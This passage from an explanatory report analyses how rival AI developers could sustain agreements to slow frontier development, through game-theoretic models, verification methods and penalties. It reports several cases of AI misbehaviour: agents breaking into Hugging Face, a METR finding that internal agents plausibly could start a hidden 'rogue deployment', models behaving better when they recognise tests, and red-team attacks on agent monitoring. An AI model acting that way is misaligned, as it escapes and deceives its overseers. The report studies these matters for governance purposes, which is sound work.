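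Developers that put more weight on future rounds may be better at keeping an agreement but slower to reach one. The longer an agreement is likely to last, the more its terms matter, and the more each side gains by holding out for better ones. The political scientist James Fearon made this point against Oye in 1998, according to study notes on Oye's essay. Suppose a developer could get 7 per round instead of 6 by refusing to sign for one round, during which both defect. It loses 3 now and gains 1 in every later round. At a weight of 0.5, the later gains are worth only 1 in total, but at 0.9 they are worth 9.

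### Why more rivals make it harder

Suppose an agreement works only if everyone keeps it, and a developer thinks each of its four rivals has an independent 0.9 chance of cooperating. The chance that all four cooperate is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. In the stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.75, this developer would cooperate with one or two such rivals (0.9 and 0.81), but not with three (0.73). To cooperate with four, it would need to think each had at least about a 0.93 chance of cooperating.

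Independence is a strong assumption, because rivals read the same news and answer to many of the same governments. If their decisions are strongly correlated, the chance that all four cooperate could be close to 0.9. That favours measures all of them can see at once, such as a public standard with a common starting date, over a series of private assurances.

Oye gives three reasons why cooperation is harder with more players. First, bargaining takes longer and each player knows less about the others. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a player that cares little about the future or can't control its own conduct. Third, punishment is harder to target, because a player that defects in reply to one defector also harms everyone else. Under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one country meant retaliating against all its allies. If four careful developers dropped their own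 safety tests because a fifth had done so, they would harm each other and the public as well as the fifth developer.

Groups can respond by agreeing on precise rules and on penalties that fall only on the defector. Japan and members of NATO kept a joint list of militarily useful goods that they would not sell to the Soviet Union. Because the list defined what counted as defection, nobody had to retaliate over sales of anything else. Groups can also start with fewer members. Two countries can open their markets to each other while keeping others out, although they gain less than from a wider agreement. But starting small doesn't work when one outsider can undo the agreement, for example by selling to a country under embargo.

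Group size also seems to affect cooperation in ways that the formula for δ doesn't capture. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran repeated games with groups of different sizes. They held constant the payoffs when everyone cooperated, when everyone defected and when one person departed from the rest, so the lowest δ that could support cooperation stayed the same. People still cooperated less in larger groups. The researchers attribute this to greater uncertainty about what the others would do, and report that group size had less effect in games where people already cooperated less.

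This fits *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, in which Axelrod and Keohane found that Oye's three conditions explained a good deal of cooperation and conflict between states, but that perceptions were "always significant and often decisive". A developer that would benefit from keeping an agreement may still break it because it misjudges the others.

### A race against a safety threshold

Oye counts a game as truly repeated only if one round doesn't greatly change the payoffs in the next, a condition he admits is restrictive. It fits AI badly, because a developer that defects on one model may start the next one with a lead.

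The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in September 2026 to find out when two firms that care only about profit would limit the pace of frontier AI development without government intervention. Their full model allows one firm to build up a lead over the other.

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds.
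2. The safety threshold, which reflects progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment. The hazard λ measures how likely it is per unit of time. At or below the threshold, the hazard is zero.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), so its own capability raises its profit at rate α and its rival's capability lowers it at rate β.
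5. Firms discount future profit at rate r.

The hazard comes from existing capability, so a firm that has gone above the threshold remains in danger while it pauses, until safety catches up.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the hazard λ is the same everywhere above the threshold. Two firms start level, on the threshold. If both pace, moving at the speed of the threshold, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1), or 0.5, and there is no danger. If both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1, but they face the hazard. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms prefer pacing together to racing together when λ is above 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

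Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader can avoid the danger for a while by pacing, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm's position. But the rival's capability will grow at the same speed either way, so racing adds the full (1 − g)α, or 1, to the leader's own growth rate. The leader keeps racing if λ is below 1, the upper cutoff.

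| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both racing; permanent pacing from the threshold cannot |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing, or both pacing |
| Above 1 | Both pacing; racing in all circumstances cannot |

When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the paper replaces it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable, and compares that with the same cutoffs. These results assume strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. A grim trigger, where both firms race forever after any departure from pacing, doesn't widen the range. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the trigger can sustain permanent pacing only if the firms value pacing at least as highly as racing. Below the lower cutoff they value racing more, so the threat of a race doesn't deter them.

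Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so its size depends on how much each firm's progress harms the other. A firm that chooses alone counts everything it would gain by racing, including the customers it would take from its rival. If both race, the gains from taking customers cancel out. If the firms took no business from each other, β would be zero and the two cutoffs would be equal.

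The cutoffs also help compare interventions. If safety research sped up from g = 0.5 to g = 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45 would then be high enough to support pacing and rule out perpetual racing, whereas before it allowed only racing. Reducing the hazard can backfire, much as safer technology does in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Suppose g is still 0.5 and two firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.6 when a discovery cuts it to 0.4. They can no longer sustain permanent pacing, and if they race instead, the chance of disaster within one unit of time rises from zero to 33 per cent.

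Firms that cooperate in this model aren't necessarily as safe as they could be. If they are patient enough, they can earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by pacing, but this exposes both to disaster. They also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### Why a leader cannot start pacing by slowing down alone

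Suppose the hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs. One firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The value of the leader's options, per unit of its current profit, is

- 0.345 if it races immediately
- 0.370 if it slows down and the rival also paces once it has caught up
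- 0.340 if it slows down and the rival keeps racing, so that the leader has to race as well.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the first and last figures, and the other comes from the same formulas. By slowing down, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the rival does afterwards, which the leader can't control. The leader also can't learn much by watching, because a follower will race until it catches up whether it then intends to keep to a slower pace or continue racing.

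The leader would still lose little by trying a slower pace. With these numbers, slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will also keep to the slower pace after catching up. So a credible promise from the rival could matter a great deal, even if the leader doubts it.

A large lead makes cooperation less attractive to the leader, who has to give it all up before joint pacing begins. At the same hazard, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever, even if it were sure its rival would cooperate. A firm that far ahead earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

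An agreement can also come too late. If the two firms are level but more than about 0.06 above the threshold, both prefer racing to waiting for safety to catch up, because their profits would stop growing while they waited and the danger would continue. Two firms that would have kept an agreement made at the threshold may therefore reject the same agreement a little later, although neither has become less cautious.

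### How long a defection can stay hidden

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately, but real companies have internal models that outsiders don't see until release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the rival and neither earns money nor creates risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for L units of time before its rival notices. By then it is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps this lead because both firms race from then on.

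With a constant hazard, the value of defecting secretly simplifies to

B(L) = 1/m − e^(−mL) × (1/m − 1/n),

where m = r − α + βg + λ and n = r − α + β + λ. The value of pacing forever is 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is 0.4 with these numbers. The longest lag that still allows pacing is the one that makes B(L) equal to 0.4.

Setting B(L) to 0.4 gives the lag L for each hazard. At a hazard of 0.9, m is 2.4 and n is 2.9, so e^(−2.4L) = 0.232 and L is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, m is 2.1 and n is 2.6, so e^(−2.1L) = 0.832 and L is about 0.09.

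| Hazard | Value of racing together | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, racing is only slightly worse than pacing, so a firm will defect for a lead of just 0.04, even though a race follows. At 0.9, it would need a lead of about 0.30. Once the hazard reaches 1, a firm gains nothing by defecting, even if its rival never finds out. Rivals who think the danger barely justifies restraint therefore need to detect defections very quickly, while those who think it is grave can tolerate slower monitoring.

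Faster detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every detection lag. Firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, and the paper mentions embedded evaluators as one way to do this.

The useful result is that the tolerable lag falls sharply as the hazard approaches the lower cutoff. The lags themselves don't translate into realistic calendar times. The discount rate is 3 per unit of time, so for a firm that discounts at 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years. The lags at hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 would then be about six years and just under eleven months, respectively. But on that scale, profits in an all-out race would grow by only about 10 per cent a year, which is too slow for the AI industry.

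The assumption that risk begins at deployment is also questionable. Most of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during security tests, and a company can use an AI system internally to speed up its research long before customers see it. Defecting secretly could therefore be more dangerous and more profitable than it is in the model.

### Three assumptions that could change the answer

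The model has only two firms. Since the hazard depends on the most capable firm, a third firm that races exposes the other two to the same danger, however carefully they pace themselves. Each firm then has to trust every other firm that could reach the frontier.

The model also assumes that no firm can change how fast safety advances, so it covers defection by moving too fast but not by cutting safety work. In practice, the speed of development and the speed of safety progress may affect each other. If engineers who would have built the next model moved to safety research, g might rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying new and more capable models, g might fall when firms slow down, which would make pacing harder to sustain.

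Finally, both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, one confident firm could again cause a race. A firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would value racing together at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it would race. A rival that put the hazard at 0.9 would then race too.

### When stopping cannot be reversed

A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats, but it is much harder to reverse a decision to break up a research team or abandon the infrastructure for the next model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can only stop for good. They begin with remarks from Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both indicated they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" of that kind.

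In this model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and then keeps earning from what it has built. The danger comes from development and disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the race always ends by the level of technology at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop, and the rival then has good reason to stop too.

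Delayed news breaks this chain. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains in danger until the rival finds out. Suppose news arrives at random at a rate ω, so that the average lag is 1/ω. When profits have the same exponential form as before and the hazard is constant and above α, racing forever is an equilibrium if

ω ≤ rα/(λ − α + β).

With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1/15, so racing forever is an equilibrium when news takes 15 or more units of time to arrive on average. Yet each firm values stopping together at 10 times its current profit and racing forever at only about 1.2 times. If news takes less than 15 units on average, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, so each waits a while for the other to stop first, but the expected delay becomes short when news is fast.

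The results are worse if a firm suspects its rival will never stop, whatever the payoffs. If each firm thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, and the other numbers stay the same, the formulas give the following results.

| Average lag | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 1.5 | Willing firms may stop together, or both may race forever |
| Between about 0.8 and 1.5 | Both race forever |
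| Shorter than about 0.8 | Racing forever is no longer certain, and willing firms may stop immediately |

Shortening the lag from 2 to 1 therefore eliminates the only good outcome. If the firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each could instead keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, so a willing firm may stop on the agreed day. When news is faster, waiting is less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first only when news is faster still, because a willing rival will then quickly find out and follow.

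Higher trust makes this much less of a problem. With an average lag of 0.5, if two willing firms each see a 10 per cent chance that the other is willing, the probability that they race forever could be as high as 59 per cent. If they each put that chance at 50 per cent, the upper limit falls below 1 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh leave restarting for later work, and their pacing model doesn't include a rival that would never slow down. Neither paper therefore shows what happens when firms can reverse their restraint but doubt that their rivals are willing to hold back. Reversible steps would probably be easier to start, since a firm that slows down and sees its rival race ahead can speed up again. Its loss depends mainly on how long it takes to notice that the rival hasn't slowed.

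## Making conduct visible to rivals

A developer that slows down has to find out whether its rivals have slowed too. It can't take their word for it, because a careless company has as much reason as a careful one to call itself careful. It should therefore rely on evidence that a careless rival would struggle to produce.

### How much a clean report should raise trust

In the stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.75, suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival is careful at 0.6, and an assessor then inspects the rival. Assessors make occasional mistakes, so a careful developer gets a clean report 95 per cent of the time. The effect of a report on trust depends on how often a careless developer would get a clean one too.

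| Chance that a careless company gets a clean report | Trust after a clean report | Trust after a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.09 |

An inspection that almost everyone passes barely changes the developer's mind. With these numbers, the developer will cooperate after seeing a clean report only if careless companies receive clean reports less than about 47 per cent of the time. Inspections that strict also make a bad report more damaging, which is one reason companies prefer lenient assessors.

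The calculation also relies on a company's past conduct being a good guide to its next decision. A company that tested thoroughly while it was well ahead may behave differently when a rival is a week from launching.

### Capability, care and commitments

Rivals can learn how capable a company's models are, how carefully it works, and whether it is keeping a particular commitment. Suppose a company has promised to test each model for three months. Its benchmark scores are evidence of capability, and the faults its tests catch or miss are evidence of care. To check the promise, a rival needs to know when testing began and ended. A company with good tools could break the promise by testing for only two months and still catch more faults than one that spent three months looking in the wrong places.

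These differences help explain why formal models seem to give conflicting results about openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities often makes a race more dangerous, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that detecting hidden progress faster makes restraint easier to sustain. Teams in the older model can learn only how far ahead or behind they are. In the newer one, a firm can also infer that its rival has raced if the rival has advanced faster than the agreed pace, and can respond.

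An agreement on pace therefore can't keep capability entirely secret, but it can limit how much detail developers reveal. Suppose two developers agree to stay below 100 on a shared scale, and one has reached 97 and the other 96. If they exchange exact scores, the second learns that cutting a little testing could put it ahead. If an assessor confirms only that both are below 100, each can check that the other is keeping the agreement without learning how close the race is. This works less well once both have reached the limit, because each can then guess that they are level.

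### The available methods

| Method | What it can reveal | Who finds out | How soon | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and system cards | Intentions and the company's own test results | Everyone | Policies in advance, test results usually at release | The company chooses what to include |
| Incident reports | Lapses in care | Officials, victims or the public | After the harm, sometimes by weeks | Companies that look less find less |
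| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Threats, weaknesses and safety methods | Member companies | When a member decides to share | Members can stay silent about their own lapses |
| Outside audits | Care and compliance over a fixed period | The auditor, then readers of its report | Weeks or months later | The scope is too narrow or the findings are out of date |
| Embedded evaluators | Care and compliance while work continues | The evaluators first, others if the terms allow | Potentially within days | The company restricts access or publication |
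| Checks on computing use | How large a training run could have been | Whoever receives the records | Potentially daily | The records don't show what the chips were doing |

#### Documents and incident reports

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety test results. Rivals can read it for free, but it often arrives too late to affect their decisions. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A rival that waits for the system card has to allow for a delay at least that long, and a model that the company never releases may not get a card at all.

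Incident reports are harder to embellish than policies because they describe things that went wrong. But the number of incidents reported can mislead, because it also depends on how many a company detects. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and detects 80 per cent of them, while another has 200 and detects 20 per cent. If both report honestly, the careful company reports 80 and the careless one 40. In November 2026, California's attorney general alleged that the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. We can't tell from that figure alone whether OpenAI was unusually careless or unusually good at detecting incidents.

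Assessors can improve such figures by testing the monitoring. If they plant 50 cases of misbehaviour and the company catches ten, its 40 reported incidents probably represent about 200 in total, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. In March 2026, METR attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents to look for weaknesses of this kind.

#### The Frontier Model Forum

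The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives developers a private way to share information that would be dangerous to publish. A company that discovers a new way around a safeguard can warn its competitors without revealing the method to criminals. The warning helps them protect their models, but it is weak evidence about the sender's own conduct. A company that has cut its tests will probably not say so, because admitting it would give competitors a reason to cut theirs.

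The Frontier Model Forum itself suggests that external evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities and risks. A warning passed between members doesn't provide that confirmation.

#### METR's look inside four companies

An outside auditor can examine material that a company would not show a competitor. METR did this on a large scale for its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026 and covering February and March of that year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR studied the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the companies' monitoring.

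METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR did not claim that this had happened. The companies had no right to approve the final report, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter that campaigns for Congress to require such assessments.

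The exercise showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine their unreleased models. It told each of them much less about whether the others were cooperating. METR's summary describes AI companies as a group, so a developer can't use it to decide how far to trust a particular rival. The findings were also at least seven weeks old when they appeared, and a company could have completed or dropped a short round of safety tests in that time. The assessment didn't cover developers outside the four.

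Auditors also need enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An investigation like this can establish that something serious happened, but a rival shouldn't take it as proof that there was nothing else to find.

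### How embedded evaluators work

Embedded evaluators work inside a company long enough to see decisions as people make them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted them to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how models are trained. He called this the key step in verifying any promise about pace. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it evaluates models and wants to do this work, but its argument about timing is sound.

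Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those the company's own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic staff can talk to the six as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR doesn't need permission to publish, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR can then say publicly whether it thought they were justified.

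OpenAI agreed to narrower terms in November. Apollo's team of six has four months there. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Critics also complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems that never reach a formal report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

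A smaller OpenAI pilot gives an evaluator much more information than it gives rivals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model. Transluce can publish results only for released models, and its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But a developer could use an unreleased model to break a promise about pace without outsiders noticing, and this arrangement would not help rivals detect it any sooner.

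Delays before publication have a similar effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the finding is that a company has exceeded an agreed pace, every week of delay lets it extend its lead. An agreement could require evaluators to send every party a short notice within days, stating only whether the company had kept its commitment, and to publish the details later. Transluce's published terms include no such notice.

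The commitment also has to be specific enough that someone could disprove it, which is almost impossible with a promise to take safety seriously. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove particular safety claims. A single clear counterexample would disprove one claim in its OpenAI pilot, that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use.

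Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors act for a public authority with legal powers, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas an AI company that has invited its evaluators can let the arrangement lapse. Rivals might reasonably treat a lapse as a bad sign, especially if the company gives no convincing reason for it.

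### Checks on computing use

Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips running for weeks or months, so records of chips and electricity can put an upper limit on how much training a company could have done in secret. For example, suppose an agreement capped training runs at one million chip-days. A company with 20,000 chips could exceed the cap in 60 days, with 1.2 million chip-days, so an inspector would want to know what those chips were doing. A company with only 10,000 chips would need at least 100 days to reach the cap.

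Metering the electricity used by AI chips doesn't depend on an employee being willing to talk, and it could supply readings every day. But the same chips can train a new model, run safety tests or answer customers' questions, and their electricity use may look much the same in each case. A company could also divide a training run between several sites or rent chips through another firm. Inspectors would need a full list of sites and a way to check what the chips were running without copying the company's code.

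A fixed cap on computing also limits capability less as methods improve. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability each year, a run at the cap next year will achieve what would take twice as much computing with today's methods, and a run the year after will achieve what would take four times as much. Computing records are therefore better evidence of whether a company has kept to a computing limit than of how capable or careful it is.

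### What openness costs

An evaluator who sees enough to judge a company also learns its secrets. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. Using one assessor at both companies makes it easier to apply the same standard, but a careless remark could reveal which company is ahead, and knowing that can make a close race more dangerous. The agreements could reduce this risk by requiring separate teams and specifying in advance which facts each team may pass on.

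Evaluators may also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce took none for its pilot, which removes the most obvious pressure. But both still need the companies to grant access, so they have some reason to be tactful if they want to return, even if nobody asks them to be.

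Safety measures can also reward appearance. A developer that knows which tests its customers and rivals will look at can train its models to pass them. The models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure results are informative about other settings. An embedded evaluator can help by looking at ordinary internal use and choosing some tests without warning. In the earlier table, this would lower the chance that a careless company gets a clean report, making the report worth more.

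### What geopolitical rivals can share

The risks are greater when the rivals are countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks in four areas of technical safety research. Some safety techniques, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, also make the models perform better, so sharing them could help a rival improve its models. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon may expose national security secrets. If the two sides build infrastructure together, one could hide a backdoor in it.

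The researchers concluded that two areas may be particularly well suited to cooperation: ways to verify claims about AI systems, and protocols, which are roughly agreed procedures. Both help make conduct visible. A method can show whether a training run stayed below a limit without revealing how to train a better model, and if both sides help design it, each has less reason to suspect a trick. The United States and the Soviet Union were still intense rivals when they worked together in a similar way on methods for verifying nuclear agreements, in the Joint Verification Experiment.

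Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating in each area but leave the benefits to later work, so they don't claim to have found the best areas. Their conclusion also concerns research into verification rather than its use. Two governments could safely develop an inspection method together and then refuse to let each other's inspectors use it.

### A test for a proposed disclosure

Before asking a developer to disclose something, it helps to name the rival whose behaviour should change and answer four questions.

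1. Does the rival's choice depend on trust? If it would defect even against a developer it knew to be careful, the disclosure can help only by triggering a penalty or some other response.
2. Would a careless developer be much less likely to produce the same evidence? If not, the rival has learned almost nothing.
3. Will the rival receive the evidence, and believe it, while it can still act on it?
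4. Will the rival also learn something about capability that makes it hurry?

Suppose two developers in a stag hunt have promised each other three months of testing. One offers to describe its tests in a system card on launch day. Its rival must decide long before then whether to keep testing, so the card would come too late to inform that decision. If nobody has checked the card, a careless company could also fake it. The developer could instead let an evaluator confirm every two weeks that the agreed tests are still running, without disclosing the scores. A careless company would find that harder to fake, and the rival would learn of a broken promise within about two weeks.

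## Changing the payoffs: penalties, rewards and shared gains

A developer caught skipping its tests may still gain from having skipped them. Getting caught changes the payoffs only if it brings a penalty, such as a fine, a lost contract or a smaller share of later profits. The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from skipping the tests.

### How large a fine has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far (a = 6, b = 0, c = 8, d = 3), a fine of more than 2 for defecting turns the game into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 3 makes cooperating the best reply whatever the rival does. These figures assume the regulator catches every defector. If it catches a defector with probability q and fines it F, the expected fine, qF, must exceed the same thresholds.

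| Chance of detection | Fine needed for a stag hunt | Fine needed to make cooperating always best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2 | More than 3 |
| 50% | More than 4 | More than 6 |
| 25% | More than 8 | More than 12 |
| 10% | More than 20 | More than 30 |

If the regulator has a 25 per cent chance of detecting defection, the fine has to exceed everything the developer would have made by defecting alone. If the regulator collects only after five years of litigation, and the developer values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, the required fine rises from 8 to about 13.5.

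Fining careful developers by mistake also means the fine has to be larger. Suppose the regulator catches 25 per cent of defectors but wrongly fines 5 per cent of careful developers. Defecting then raises a developer's chance of being fined by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 10 to deter it. At that level, a careful developer loses about 0.5 on average.

Larger fines can make up for weak detection only if developers can pay them. If a company could pay no more than 5, a regulator would have to catch at least 40 per cent of defectors.

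The calculation for rewards is similar. Paying each careful developer a little over 2 makes mutual cooperation worth more than defecting alone. But the funder has to keep paying for as long as developers stay careful, whereas a regulator rarely has to collect a fine that works.

### Making the defector pay the careful developer

Now suppose that a lone defector has to pay 3 to the rival that kept its promise. Defecting alone falls from 8 to 5, and cooperating alone rises from 0 to 3. The trust threshold becomes

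(3 − 3) / [(3 − 3) + (6 − 5)] = 0,

so any trust at all is enough. If the state kept the same 3, the threshold would be 0.75, because the careful developer would still get nothing when its rival cheated. One payment does two jobs when it goes to the developer that the cheating harmed.

A transfer, like a fine, only works if defection is detected. If an assessor catches only a quarter of lone defectors, the payment has to be 12. A transfer also gives each developer a reason to accuse the other, since a successful false accusation pays as much as a true one, so an independent assessor should decide whether a developer has defected. If both developers defect, no money changes hands, so the transfer doesn't punish either of them.

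The main proposals for AI differ in who pays and when.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives the money or help | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer whose system does harm | The victims | After the harm |
| Forfeited bond | The developer that deploys without a safety certificate | The state or a fund | At deployment |
| Windfall clause | A developer with enormous profits | The public | Once its profits pass a set share of the world economy |
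| Promise to assist | The developer that stands aside | The leading project | When the leader is close to success |
| Matchmaker's fee | Both developers in a deal | Safety researchers | When the developers share resources |

### Liability and bonds

In the invented market with the three-month tests, full liability ended the race, but partial liability can be enough. A developer that skips the tests gains 20 in sales and loses 15 to accidents, while strangers lose another 10. Skipping the tests becomes a net loss once courts make the developer pay strangers more than 5, or more than half of what they lost. If only a quarter of them win their cases, the awards have to be more than twice what the winners lost.

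This calculation fails for rare disasters that cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 25 comes entirely from a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing 2,500, and the developer has assets of 500. However strict the law, the developer can pay no more than 500, so its expected payment is only 5. Skipping the tests is then worth 65 to it when its rival tests, compared with 50 for running them. Liability would deter it only if it could pay more than 2,000.

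A penalty for the conduct itself can be far smaller. If the same developer forfeited a bond whenever it released an untested model, any bond above 15 would be enough to deter it, because it would lose the money every time instead of once in a hundred times. The developer could also afford a bond of that size.

Tan proposes such a bond for the race to deploy AGI. The leader would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the earlier example, deployment cost 8, the system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a failure cost each of two players 100. Each player deployed once its system was worth 10, but if both players' losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the system is worth more than 60. Tan calculates that to make the leader wait until then, the bond has to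 be twice what a disaster costs each player, or 200 here. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller bonds still help. A bond of 50 would make the leader wait until its system was worth 22.5 instead of 10.

However, the calculation doesn't match the proposal. Tan describes a developer that loses its bond for deploying without a certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, but the formula assumes the developer loses it only if the system fails. If the loss is certain, a bond of 40 deters as much as the formula's 200. The proposal is therefore more affordable than Tan suggests, although 40 would still be an enormous sum if the disaster were global.

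The custodian already holds the money, so the developer can't go back on its promise to pay. But the certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and a government that fears a foreign rival may waive the rule for its own leading company just when the rule matters most. Tan adds that a leader expecting total dominance might deploy anyway and accept losing the bond. A bond tied to deployment also wouldn't have covered most of the 2026 break-ins, because they happened during testing.

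### Sharing a windfall

An agreement can make winning less valuable instead of penalizing defection. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The donation rate would rise with a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

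| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

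They aimed to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone. They mention only in passing that spreading the money across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. Tan nevertheless treats the clause as a way to slow the race by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

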